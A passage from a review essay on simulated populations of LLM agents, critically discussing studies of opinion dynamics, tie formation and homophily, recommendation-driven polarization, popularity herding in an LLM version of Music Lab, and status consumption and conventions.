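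In further runs, Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, and the Gemma agents began to change their opinions. When ten agents started out strongly agreeing and ninety strongly disagreeing, agreement spread widely at h = 0, but at h = 0.25 and above close to 90% of the group still disagreed. Following the local majority explains much of this, since at h = 0 each of the ninety is told that all its neighbours strongly agree. But the ten are also told that all their neighbours strongly disagree. If every agent simply accepted what it was told, the two sides would meet at the midpoint after three rounds and stay there. The groups moved past the midpoint towards agreement, so Gemma must have shifted more readily towards agreement than away from it.

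The same information had a stranger effect on Llama. With a minority of ten, the minority's opinion, "agree", became dominant at every level of homophily (h) up to 0.75, although most agents must have learned that most of their neighbours disagreed. With a minority of thirty, the groups at 0.5 and 0.75 stayed divided. Majority-following cannot explain why the smaller minority did better. Cau and colleagues used only one network for each level of homophily, so some of this pattern may be due to the particular networks.

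The first version of the study stressed "agreement drift", a tendency to move towards agreement. The revised version drops the phrase and concludes that the outcome depends on the model as well as the network. This is a safer claim, because Gemma did not drift until it had information about its neighbours. Llama's drift could also reflect a leaning towards the view that the ship is the same, rather than a general tendency to agree. The agents only discussed the claim that the ship is the same, and in the earlier debates Llama groups moved towards mild disagreement with the claim that it is different.

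### The ties that agents choose

People tend to form ties with those who already have many connections (preferential attachment), with friends of their friends (triadic closure) and with those who resemble them (homophily). In *Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) found all three tendencies in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when agents built or extended artificial networks.

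In the test of homophily, 50 agents each had a random hobby, favourite colour and home location, and could form up to five links. They favoured agents who shared these attributes. A shared colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby, but a shared lucky number mattered much less. Psychologists have shown in experiments that people also form groups on trivial grounds, so the result for colour could be realistic.

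Papachristou and Yuan gave agents profiles from real networks and asked them to pick one new contact from a list. In Caltech's Facebook network, similarity had the largest effect on Llama's choices. Raising a candidate's similarity by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 11 (e^2.43). The same increase multiplied the odds by 2.3 for mutual contacts and 1.3 for popularity.

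In a company network, the agents usually preferred people unlike themselves, because employees sought out managers. So whether these models show homophily, a preference for similar people, depends on the setting. When a recommendation system picked the candidates in this network, Llama switched to preferring similar colleagues, but the other models did not.

To compare language models with people, Papachristou and Yuan asked 100 people to choose among three possible friends at college and 103 people to choose among three possible contacts at work, and gave the models the same choices. Each profile listed the candidate's similarity to the participant, number of connections and number of mutual contacts. People and models both preferred similar candidates as friends and dissimilar ones as work contacts, and they ranked the three attributes in the same order.

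The matching order is fairly weak evidence, since three items can be ordered in only six ways. The estimated choice probabilities were usually close too, which is more convincing. However, the models' choices were much more alike than those of different people. A simulated population could therefore have the right average preference and still produce an unrealistic network. The survey also asked about hypothetical profiles with the relevant numbers written out, and people rarely choose their friends that way.

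Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied which attributes divide a network most. They used each of four models to grow networks of 350 agents, in which each new agent saw 50 random members and linked to three. When the prompt showed only how many connections each member had, the models mostly chose those with the most. This is more extreme than ordinary preferential attachment, in which well-connected members are only more likely to gain links.

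Adding one personal attribute to the agents' prompts changed which agents they chose to link to. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured this effect by assortativity, which is 1 when every link joins two agents from the same group and 0 when links are unrelated to the attribute. With two equal groups, an assortativity of 0.9 means that 95% of links are within a group. For GPT-4o mini, assortativity was close to 1 for nearly every attribute. Across the four models, political orientation (liberal or conservative) divided the networks most, and gender and education divided them least.

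Links between groups were more common in one direction than the other. Agents described as male linked to female ones more often than the reverse, and agents without a college degree linked to graduates more often than graduates linked to them. The groups that attracted more of these links had more connections on average. Even before an agent writes anything, its description can thus affect how many others will hear from it.

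This design probably exaggerates homophily. The prompt described each member by only one attribute and one number, so a model had little other information and could easily have treated the attribute as the point of the exercise. The weak effect of lucky numbers in the other study suggests that models don't treat every attribute as a reason to connect, but religion or politics may seem like an obvious reason. A fairer test would include the attribute in a realistic profile with a dozen other details.

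### How choosing ties and being influenced reinforce each other

On a real platform, agents' attributes and links change at the same time, whereas Mehdizadeh and Hilbert kept the attributes fixed and Cau and colleagues kept the links fixed. Suppose an agent mildly favours a policy and follows people on both sides. It unfollows the person it disagrees with most and follows someone more like-minded. It now reads more arguments in favour and fewer against, so its opinion is less likely to move towards the other side and may harden. The opponents it still follows then seem more extreme by comparison, and it unfollows another. If many agents do this, they can form echo chambers, clusters in which agents hear almost nothing but their own opinion.

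Under the DeGroot rule, changing ties can keep two camps from reaching agreement. Suppose two camps of equal size start at 1 and −1, and every agent gives a share q of its attention to the other camp. Each round multiplies the gap between the camps by 1 − 2q. If q stays at 0.25, the gap halves every round and soon disappears. But if agents also halve q each round by changing whom they follow, the gap is multiplied by 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 and so on. The product of these factors never falls below about 0.29, so the camps settle near 0.29 and −0.29, although no agent is stubborn and none ever cuts off the other side completely. As with positions that harden over time, the camps still end up agreeing if q shrinks more slowly, as 1/t.

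Agents can also dilute the other side's influence by adding friends on their own side. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) placed two camps of twenty agents at opposite extremes. They kept the chance of a link between the camps at 4% and raised the chance within a camp from 10% to 50% and then to 100%. Polarization followed a different course in each network. They present this as a result that standard numerical models miss, but a model that averages neighbours' opinions would predict at least a difference in speed, because the share of an agent's neighbours on the other side falls from about 30% to about 4% as links within the camps increase.

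In these calculations, changing ties can preserve a disagreement but not widen it. The camps move apart only if agents become more extreme after hearing from their own side or react against the other side. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found both reactions in single exchanges about remote work. After a more moderate message from their own side, agents became more extreme in 18–23% of cases, depending on the model. After a message from the other side, they moved further towards their own side in 27–40% of cases.

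Agents were most likely to change their opinion when it differed from the sender's by 0.4 to 0.6. At the maximum difference of 2, they changed it in only 8–24% of cases. This resembles bounded confidence, except that the likelihood of change declines gradually instead of dropping to zero at a cut-off.

The tone of a message also mattered. When the researchers added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, the share of opponents who moved towards the sender's position fell from 53% to 27%. Contact between camps may therefore do little to bring them together if the messages are hostile.

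Neighbours in a network can agree because agents chose ties to others who shared their opinions, because neighbours influenced each other, or both. An experimenter can separate the two causes by running the same simulation once with the ties fixed and once with the opinions fixed.

### When opinions and ties change together

*Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, by Gu, Luo and colleagues, simulates a network in which both opinions and ties change, and compares the result with real networks. It uses three datasets: tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, tweets from August 2022 about the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US presidential election. The simulation draws on about 1,000 of the most active users from each dataset. Each agent starts with a real user's past posts instead of an assigned score.

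At each of 2,000 steps, one randomly chosen agent read a few posts and wrote one of its own. With probability p, it then dropped one contact and chose a new one, usually from five random strangers. Replacing each dropped contact keeps the number of ties constant, on the assumption that people have limited attention.

Gu and colleagues compared five language models with two baselines. In one, opinions and ties changed at random. In the other, numerical agents moved towards their neighbours' opinions, dropped the contact least like them and added the most similar candidate. The main measure was modularity, which is high when most ties fall within tightly linked communities. These are the average errors in modularity compared with the real networks:

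| Dataset | Random changes | Numerical rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccination | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.026–0.029 |
| Ukraine war | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.023 |
| US election (Bluesky) | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016–0.024 |

All five language models beat the numerical rule on modularity, but on Bluesky the rule came closer than any of them to the real network's average distance between users and to how strongly similar users were linked. Gu and colleagues report that the best value of p was 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for COVID-19 and 0.5 for Ukraine. To the extent that they chose p to match each network, the small errors show a good fit rather than accurate prediction.

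The agents were much worse at reproducing changes of opinion. Most real users never changed their stance, so a model can score 80–90% by predicting no change. Among users who did change, random updating gave the right stance about 33% of the time. The best result was 46%, for Qwen on Ukraine, and some models did worse than the numerical rule. A simulation can evidently produce a realistic-looking network while getting most individual changes of opinion wrong.

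On the COVID-19 data, modularity fell faster when agents changed contacts more often (higher p), so this did not strengthen the echo chambers. The result can still be consistent with the feedback loop, which needs a supply of like-minded candidates as well as a preference for them. The real network was already strongly divided at the start, and agents could only choose among five random strangers. Replacing a tie inside a tight community with a tie to whichever of the five agrees with the agent most will often create a link out of that community.

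The models also disagreed about whom to connect with. Given the same prompts, two models agreed on whom to drop in 58–74% of cases and on whom to add in 44–55%. They agreed on both decisions only about 30% of the time.

### Recommending contacts or content

Social platforms recommend both new contacts and posts to read. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared these two kinds of recommendation in networks of 100 agents with about five contacts each. One version added 200 ties before the discussion began. The other kept the original ties but showed every post to four extra agents. In both versions, an average post reached about nine agents instead of five.

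Both versions used one of two methods to choose which agents to connect or show posts to. One favoured pairs of agents with many contacts in common, and the other also factored in how similar their opinions were. The agents kept no memory of earlier posts, and each prompt gave the agent's current opinion and described how stubborn the agent was.

The researchers measured polarization by the variance of opinions, which is 0 when all agents agree and 1 when half are at each extreme. After 200 posts, it averaged 0.64 without recommendations. Recommending new ties based on shared contacts raised it by 0.05, and recommending extra posts based partly on opinion raised it by 0.12. These were the smallest and largest of four increases, all statistically significant.

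Part of the increase came from agents reading more. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of exposures, the averages with recommendations were 0.68 to 0.72. The remaining differences of 0.04 to 0.08 are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.15. There is little sign that it matters whether a platform recommends contacts or content.

Opinions also polarized without recommendations. Their variance probably started at about 0.2 or less, given how the researchers drew the starting opinions, so ordinary discussion among neighbours probably added far more polarization than any recommendation did. The recommendation system therefore seems to be a minor cause, at least among these agents. However, the agents started in communities of similar opinion, which an earlier recommendation system could have helped to create.

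Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarization than moderate numbers, perhaps because they brought agents into contact with opposing views. The simulation assumed that agents accept every suggested contact and read every suggested post. People ignore most suggestions, and if they mainly accept those that match their views, recommendations could increase polarization more than they did in the simulation.

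Gu and colleagues, again using the COVID-19 data, varied only how contacts were recommended to agents. Recommending the users whose posts were most similar to the agent's own produced the most divided network, with a modularity of 0.745. Modularity was 0.711 for friends of friends, 0.689 for random candidates, and 0.679 for the users furthest away in the network.

They also conclude that friend-of-friend recommendations increase polarization the most and that recommending distant contacts reduces it the most. The evidence doesn't support this, because they measured polarization as the difference between the share of posts in favour and the share against. A group split evenly into two hostile camps scores 0, and a group in complete agreement scores 1. They found that friend-of-friend recommendations made the discussion more one-sided, which might be a step towards consensus. The more even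 balance when distant contacts were recommended might be a deeper split.

### Why some groups reach consensus and others polarize

Differences in how researchers measure polarization explain some of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it. Five sets of experiments with quite different outcomes also differed in other ways:

| Study | Starting opinions | What the prompts asked of agents | Ties | Outcome |
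|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | Random: for, neutral or against | Give stated weights to own and others' opinions | Fixed | Near consensus |
| Chuang and colleagues | Evenly spread | Play a persona; in some runs, show confirmation bias | Random pairs | Convergence, except with confirmation bias |
| Cau and colleagues | All at the two extremes | Accept, reject or ignore an argument | Fixed | Llama usually left the extremes; Gemma stayed |
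| Gu and colleagues, assigned opinions | Mostly near neutral | Write posts and choose contacts | Changing | ChatGPT split; Gemini moved towards consensus |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Mostly moderate, similar within communities | Update with a stated level of stubbornness | Fixed | Polarization |

The fourth row gives the clearest evidence that whether agents agree or polarize can depend on the model used. Before using real data, Gu and colleagues gave agents numerical opinions on COVID-19 vaccines and let them change their ties. ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents became more uniformly positive under the same procedure.

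Gemini's consensus is little evidence of persuasion, because the model often wrote neutral or even supportive posts when the researchers told it to write anti-vaccine ones. Agents assigned to oppose vaccination therefore often didn't argue against it, and their neighbours had less to disagree with. Any study that assigns unpopular opinions should check that agents express them before it reports that a group has come to agree. Gu and colleagues gave up assigning scores for this reason and used real posts instead.

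The topic also matters, because a shared leaning pulls all the agents to the same side. Chuang and colleagues chose factual claims on which GPT-3.5 had a strong leaning. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used remote work, which has no correct answer, and most of the models they tested had only a slight tendency to move opinions one way, between −0.03 and 0.02 per exchange. With such a weak shared pull, agents could drift towards whichever extreme was nearer.

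Starting opinions can even change whether polarization appears to rise or fall. In the experiment with two camps at opposite extremes, polarization began at its maximum and fell, while in the larger networks, where most agents started out moderate, it rose. Both experiments were about remote work and used the same kind of agent, so these agents should not be described as either polarizing or depolarizing. Cau and colleagues' agents also started at the extremes, where they could only keep their opinions or become more moderate.

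Prompts can directly produce agreement or polarization. Yazici and colleagues told agents how much weight to give to others, which makes convergence likely, and Chuang and colleagues prevented convergence by instructing agents to show confirmation bias. In Cau and colleagues' debates, a rule outside the model moved an agent away from any argument it rejected, so some of the division may come from that rule. Gu and colleagues note that some earlier simulations, including one of echo chambers by Wang, Liu and colleagues, relied on prompt design or set out to produce echo chambers. Polarization is more informative when neither the prompt nor the update rule is designed to produce it.

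Personas probably explain less of the difference. Chuang and colleagues' agents had detailed personas and still converged, while Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' agents had little more than an opinion and a level of stubbornness, and they moved apart. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in many other ways. A stronger test would be to rerun the remote-work simulation with full personas and change nothing else.

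Network structure seems to matter most when agents respond to their neighbours but do not all lean strongly the same way. In the Ship of Theseus debates, homophily made no difference to Gemma agents until they learned their neighbours' opinions. It then determined whether a minority of ten could spread its view. When a model leans strongly towards one opinion, as Gemini did on vaccines, separating the two camps may only delay agreement, because both camps are moving towards that opinion anyway.

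## How recommendations and popularity counts change what agents choose

On a shopping site or a music chart, users often see what earlier users picked but not why, and each pick changes what the next user sees. Agents that recommend or rank things for people can be in the same position. Experiments on this measure agents' preferences, meaning what they pick from a set of options, rather than the opinions they state. In the largest experiment, the agents do not exchange messages.

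### How a few early votes can decide the outcome

Suppose two songs are equally good and each starts with one vote. Each new voter picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of the votes. The first voter is equally likely to pick either song. If that voter picks song A, A has two of the three votes, and the next voter picks A with probability 2/3. The chance that both new votes go to A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both go to B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one vote each. After any number of new votes, every possible split is equally likely. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

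In two parallel worlds that both follow this rule, A's final share will differ by about 33 percentage points on average. If 720 voters in each world tossed a fair coin instead, the shares would differ by only about two percentage points. Someone who saw just one world would probably think the winning song was the better one.

Under this rule, the leading song's share of the votes does not grow on average, because a song with 70% of the votes gets the next vote 70% of the time. Early votes matter because later ones preserve the split that arose by chance. Agents that choose the majority option more often than its share of the votes, as many of De Marzo and colleagues' agents did, would also enlarge the lead.

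### The human Music Lab

A real market might not behave like this, because songs differ in quality and people have their own tastes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building an online music market called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to play, rated them and could then download them.

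Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight parallel worlds, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. One experiment arranged the songs in a grid in random order, and another listed them from most to least downloaded.

Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with counts, and a song's success varied more from world to world. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity among people who saw no counts, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

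### The same design with LLM agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design to 13 language models. They used a music generator to produce 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned about the songs or their popularity in training. The agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

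An agent saw all 48 song titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each song to others. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. Each agent acted only once.

Each model was tested in 17 worlds that contained no other models. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. Eight worlds with weak influence had 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside titles in random order. Eight worlds with strong influence also had 720 agents each, who saw the titles ordered by count, with this ordering stated in the prompt. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

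Hashemi and colleagues treat a song's share of the recommendations in the independent world as its intrinsic appeal to that model. To measure how far a world with counts moved away from these shares, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + p₄₈ ln(p₄₈/q₄₈)

pᵢ is song i's share in the world with counts, and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. Both are calculated after adding half a recommendation to every song's count, so that no share is zero. D is 0 when the two sets of shares match. If there were only two songs, with equal shares in the independent world and a 90–10 split in the world with counts, D would be 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

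Their other measure, unpredictability, comes from Music Lab and is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. In the two-song example it would be 1/3. With 48 songs it cannot exceed 2/48, or about 0.042, because the shares in each world add up to 1. Multiplying it by 24 gives the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs to match another world.

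If popularity counts drove all eight worlds to the same song, divergence could be high but unpredictability would be zero. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat divergence as a sign of herding and use unpredictability to detect cascades, in which small early differences become self-reinforcing.

### How much the counts changed

Popularity counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. The eight non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

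Recommendations were less predictable under strong influence than when agents chose independently. When Hashemi and colleagues split the independent agents of a non-reasoning model into two random halves, about 7% of one half's recommendations would have had to change to match the other's. Between two worlds with strong influence, the figure was about 70%. If agents simply chose among 48 equally good songs in proportion to existing votes, with each song starting at one vote, it would be about 50%. The comparison is loose because the LLM worlds started with no votes, which gives the first few recommendations more weight. Still, these models seem to have copied one another at least as much as agents following that simple rule would.

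The non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while the reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable on average. All 13 models were less predictable than people when titles appeared in random order, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable with the ranked list.

Popularity counts also concentrated recommendations on fewer songs. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has the entire share. For the non-reasoning models, it averaged 0.40 without counts, 0.74 under weak influence and 0.84 under strong influence. For the reasoning models, it rose less, from 0.53 to 0.66 and 0.72, which was also a smaller increase than among people. Reasoning models could still diverge more than people did, because divergence also depends on which songs become hits.

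Reducing the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 left the non-reasoning models slightly more divergent and slightly less predictable. Letting agents read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four cut the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. But unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020, so on average about half of one world's recommendations would still have had to change to match another's.

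### The first thirty agents

If early choices decide the outcome, they should predict later ones better than a song's appeal does. Hashemi and colleagues tested this by correlating each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world. They compared the result with the correlation between songs' shares in the worlds with counts and in the independent world:

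| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (mean) | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models (mean) | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
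| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

With the ranked list, the choices of the first 30 Gemma 3 4B agents almost completely determined the later ranking, and the songs' appeal to the model hardly mattered. The models' early choices predicted the later ranking better than the songs' appeal did in every case except GPT-5 under weak influence. Among people, this was true only when popularity also determined a song's place in the list.

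A high correlation with the first 30 agents doesn't by itself prove that later agents copied them, because both groups share the model's tastes. Even without counts, LLM agents concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19. Thirty agents therefore probably predict the choices of the rest of their population better than thirty people do. Calculating the same correlation in the independent world would show how much better. Shared tastes could account for some of the small gap in reasoning models, but they can hardly explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, because appeal predicted so little there.

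### Capability and reasoning

More capable models followed the counts less. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other tasks. Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when two orderings are exactly opposite, was −0.85 between capability and divergence under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The correlation between capability and unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent baseline, was about −0.7 in both conditions.

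It is hard to say whether capability or reasoning makes the difference, since the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11. Two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, scored 19. Under strong influence, DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than every non-reasoning model, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 24. That suggests reasoning helps, but GPT-5 nano did less well, so reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off would be a cleaner test.

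Reasoning models can still consider the counts. Popularity came up in every log of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, whether or not the list was sorted by it. Hashemi and colleagues expect better models to become less susceptible on simple tasks like this one, but warn that the trend might not hold on harder tasks, or when agents can talk to one another and have incentives to conform.

### Whether cascades correct themselves

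A song can recover from an unlucky start if agents give enough weight to the song itself. Salganik and Watts tested this in another human experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. Some of them saw inverted counts that made unpopular songs look popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but Hashemi and colleagues recount that songs with high appeal eventually recovered.

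Hashemi and colleagues looked for such recovery in their own data and in the original Music Lab data. They split the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half and measured how well each half's song ranking correlated with the independent ranking. Among people, the correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with songs in a grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with songs in a ranked list. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues call these cascades "runaway", but note that they might still correct over a longer run.

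An experiment might need to run for a very long time to show that votes eventually match what agents would choose without seeing counts. Suppose 70% of agents would choose song A if they saw no counts. Each agent follows its own taste with probability 1 − a and copies in proportion to the existing votes with probability a. The expected gap between A's share of the votes and 70% then shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−a), where n is the number of votes so far. As the votes grow from 30 to 720, 20% of the gap remains if a = 0.5, but 73% remains if a = 0.9. Halving the gap takes four times as many votes if a = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many if a = 0.9. An experiment with 720 agents could therefore easily fail to detect the correction, even though this population would always correct itself eventually.

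### How far the comparison with people holds

Hashemi and colleagues do not treat the human results as a controlled comparison. People heard recordings, while agents read lyrics, and people may enjoy a song with dull lyrics. People also downloaded songs for themselves, while agents recommended them to others. Someone recommending a song may have good reason to consider how many others liked it, even if their own taste hasn't changed.

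The agents also picked their four songs from titles alone. A title such as "Plastic Moons" reveals little about the quality of the lyrics, so the popularity count may have been the most useful information they had. This would explain why agents diverged less when they could read twelve songs. People also had little information before listening, but they could choose how many songs to sample. A matched experiment would give people the same lyrics and the same two steps.

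The figure of nine times the human divergence probably exaggerates the difference in susceptibility. Divergence depends heavily on songs that were very unpopular in the independent world. A song that takes 20% of the recommendations in a world with counts adds about 0.6 to the divergence if its independent share was 1%, but about 1.1 if it was 0.1%. LLM agents gave more songs very small shares in the independent world, so an equally large rise in a song's popularity would tend to add more to their divergence than to people's. Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the non-reasoning models were only a little more than twice as susceptible as people.

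The ranked list introduces an error in the opposite direction. People strongly preferred songs near the top even when the order was random, while most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. People who saw the ranked list were therefore responding partly to position rather than popularity. Hashemi and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by listing the songs from least to most popular.

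The agents in each LLM world also all ran on the same model, so they shared both their tastes and their way of reacting to popularity counts. Worlds that mix several models might be harder to push toward one option.

### Likes on posts

Music Lab counts only go up, which gives early choices a lasting advantage. Votes may matter less when new posts keep replacing old ones. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, twelve agents wrote short posts about platform policy for six rounds and voted on one another's posts. In one condition, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the control condition, each agent saw only the topic.

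A secondary measure was the similarity of wording among the final posts, scored from 0 to 1 with distinctive words weighted more than common ones. The feed raised similarity by 0.008 across four smaller models and by 0.011 across three larger ones. The increase is very unlikely to be chance, but it is tiny, and posts with more similar wording don't necessarily express the same opinion. Among agents who began on a designated side of the issue, the feed reduced the share who stayed there by 3.9 percentage points with the smaller models, mainly because of Qwen 3.5 4B. With the larger models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

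The experiment also cannot show whether the likes had any effect, because agents in the control condition saw no posts. Reading five random posts might make wording just as similar. The researchers suggest testing this with a randomly ordered feed.

### Recommendations from friends

A friend's recommendation carries information that a count does not, such as who is recommending and how reliable they have been. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GGBond*, built a simulation in which agents recommend films to their friends. When a recommendation arrives, the program calculates the agent's motivation to watch the film:

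C = 0.40 I + 0.35 N + 0.20 R − 0.25 K

Here I is the closeness of the friend, N the novelty of the film, R the chance of getting something back from the friend, and K the perceived risk of a bad choice. The higher C is, the more likely the agent is to watch the film. Other formulas determine the agent's rating and which friends it tells. The ratings then update the friendships and the agent's mood, and the films it accepts update its interests, so one round's recommendations affect the next.

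The program makes these decisions without the language model, which only writes a review or a message afterward. GGBond therefore measures how its equations behave and offers no evidence about how a language model responds to a friend's advice.

After each round, a recommendation algorithm also offered every agent twenty films. Agents accepted 21.6% of these films if they had never interacted with friends, and between 45% and 51% after thirty rounds, depending on the algorithm. Other results in the study suggest that acceptance rose mostly because agents became easier to please, although Zhong and colleagues attribute the increase to better personalization. With the most successful algorithm, the twenty films initially included 17.2% of all the films an agent liked, and 18.1% after thirty rounds. The number of liked films on the list more than doubled but remained nearly the same share of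 all the films the agent liked, so the agent must have come to like about twice as many films overall.

It is also unclear why the agents became easier to please. The program calculates a rating by adding random noise to a predicted rating, then defines satisfaction as the difference between the two. Satisfaction is therefore pure noise that averages zero, so on average it should not improve an agent's mood or strengthen its friendships, although the model's social feedback loop relies on it to do both. Letting the language model decide whether to watch the film, and comparing its choices with the formula's, would be a simple way to make the simulation informative about LLM agents.

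### Status goods

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemma 3 27B, make the agents' choices. For five simulated days, they placed 50 agents with Los Angeles personas in a market that sold food, gadgets, clothing and accessories. In the social condition, each agent also went on a first date with a new partner every day. The agent learned one item its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, before the two talked for 80 turns. It kept its memories of the date when it returned to the market.

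Expensive clothes and accessories made up 35% of purchases among agents that went on dates and 21% among agents that did not. These items received 31% of the bids from agents that dated and about 12% from those that did not. The difference in purchases was smaller with invented brands, which made up 29% of purchases with dates and 18% without. Because a difference remained, the model's knowledge of famous brands does not fully explain the effect.

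Prices for some of these goods rose steeply. In one run, a Beanie Baby toy went from $9 to $200. Demand for Labubu dolls, another toy, rose along with their price, which economists call a Veblen effect. To test whether rising prices caused the demand, Cross and colleagues held all prices at their starting level. Status goods then made up 48% of purchases, more than before, so agents wanted the goods even when prices did not rise.

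Cross and colleagues conclude that exposure to other agents, not cost, drives demand. The experiment only partly supports this. A Chanel handbag is expensive even at its starting price, so agents may have wanted it partly for that reason, and holding prices down also made it easier to afford. Selling the same handbag for the price of an ordinary one would be a better test.

The dates may also have increased demand without any imitation, because an agent with a first date every evening has a reason to buy nice clothes whatever the last partner wore. A control in which agents go on dates but learn nothing about their partners' clothes would separate a wish to impress from copying. Fashion came up in 85.6% of the conversations, so the control would also need to keep agents from discussing it.

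Another intervention gives better evidence that agents pick up tastes from others. After the first five days, Cross and colleagues added influencers, agents instructed to dismiss mainstream luxury as inauthentic and praise either "hipster" or "streetwear" goods. In the example runs, demand rose for whichever style the influencers praised. When they praised streetwear, demand for hipster goods stayed flat. A vintage film camera received 54 bids on the tenth day, the most of any item. But the Chanel handbag still sold for between $2,000 and $3,900, so the influencers created new status goods without destroying the handbag's status.

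Of the 13 models in the LLM Music Lab, Gemma 3 27B diverged furthest under weak influence, so other models might respond less to their dates' clothing.

### Banner colours and coffee orders

Cross and colleagues studied some conventions that have little to do with money. They asked agents to choose one of five colours for a social media banner and to order coffee black or with cow's, oat or almond milk. They compared the Los Angeles agents with agents given personas from Kerala, India, and tested both populations with and without social life.

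The Kerala agents chose green banners more than 70% of the time even without social contact, and contact raised that share. The Los Angeles agents started with more varied preferences, and contact moved them towards green and away from violet. In the coffee test, the Los Angeles agents mostly chose oat milk or black coffee, and contact led them to order more black coffee. The Kerala agents overwhelmingly chose cow's milk.

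The agents had different preferences before any contact, presumably because the model associates their personas with different tastes, and the results mainly show that contact strengthened some of those preferences. Cross and colleagues instead interpret the resulting differences as path-dependent conventions, meaning that a population could have settled on another option if its early choices had been different. If the outcome depended on chance early choices, populations with the same personas would settle on different colours in different runs. Music Lab used parallel worlds to test this, but an average over ten runs cannot show it. The market offers better evidence of path dependence, because the status good with the highest price varied between runs.

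Contact may have changed these choices through approval as well as copying. In the social condition, an agent with an amber banner might learn that a popular creator with the same colour had shared one of its photos, and an agent that ordered oat milk might hear a friendly joke about being on the oat milk team. Agents without social life received no such reactions. Showing agents what others chose, without any praise, would test whether the choices alone are enough to establish a convention.

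## How agents take on traits and personalities from one another

A trait, such as a taste in music or an outgoing personality, should outlast the conversation that produced it and show up in more than one situation. This makes it harder to test whether agents pick up traits from one another than whether they influence a single choice, such as a banner colour or a coffee order. Few of the studies that report trait changes check whether the changes would also have happened without peers.

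### How a simulation stores a trait

The simplest way to store a trait is as an entry in a list of features, as in Axelrod's model. If an agent adopts a neighbour's taste in music, the program overwrites the agent's music entry and puts the new list in the agent's later prompts, so the change lasts until the program overwrites that entry again.

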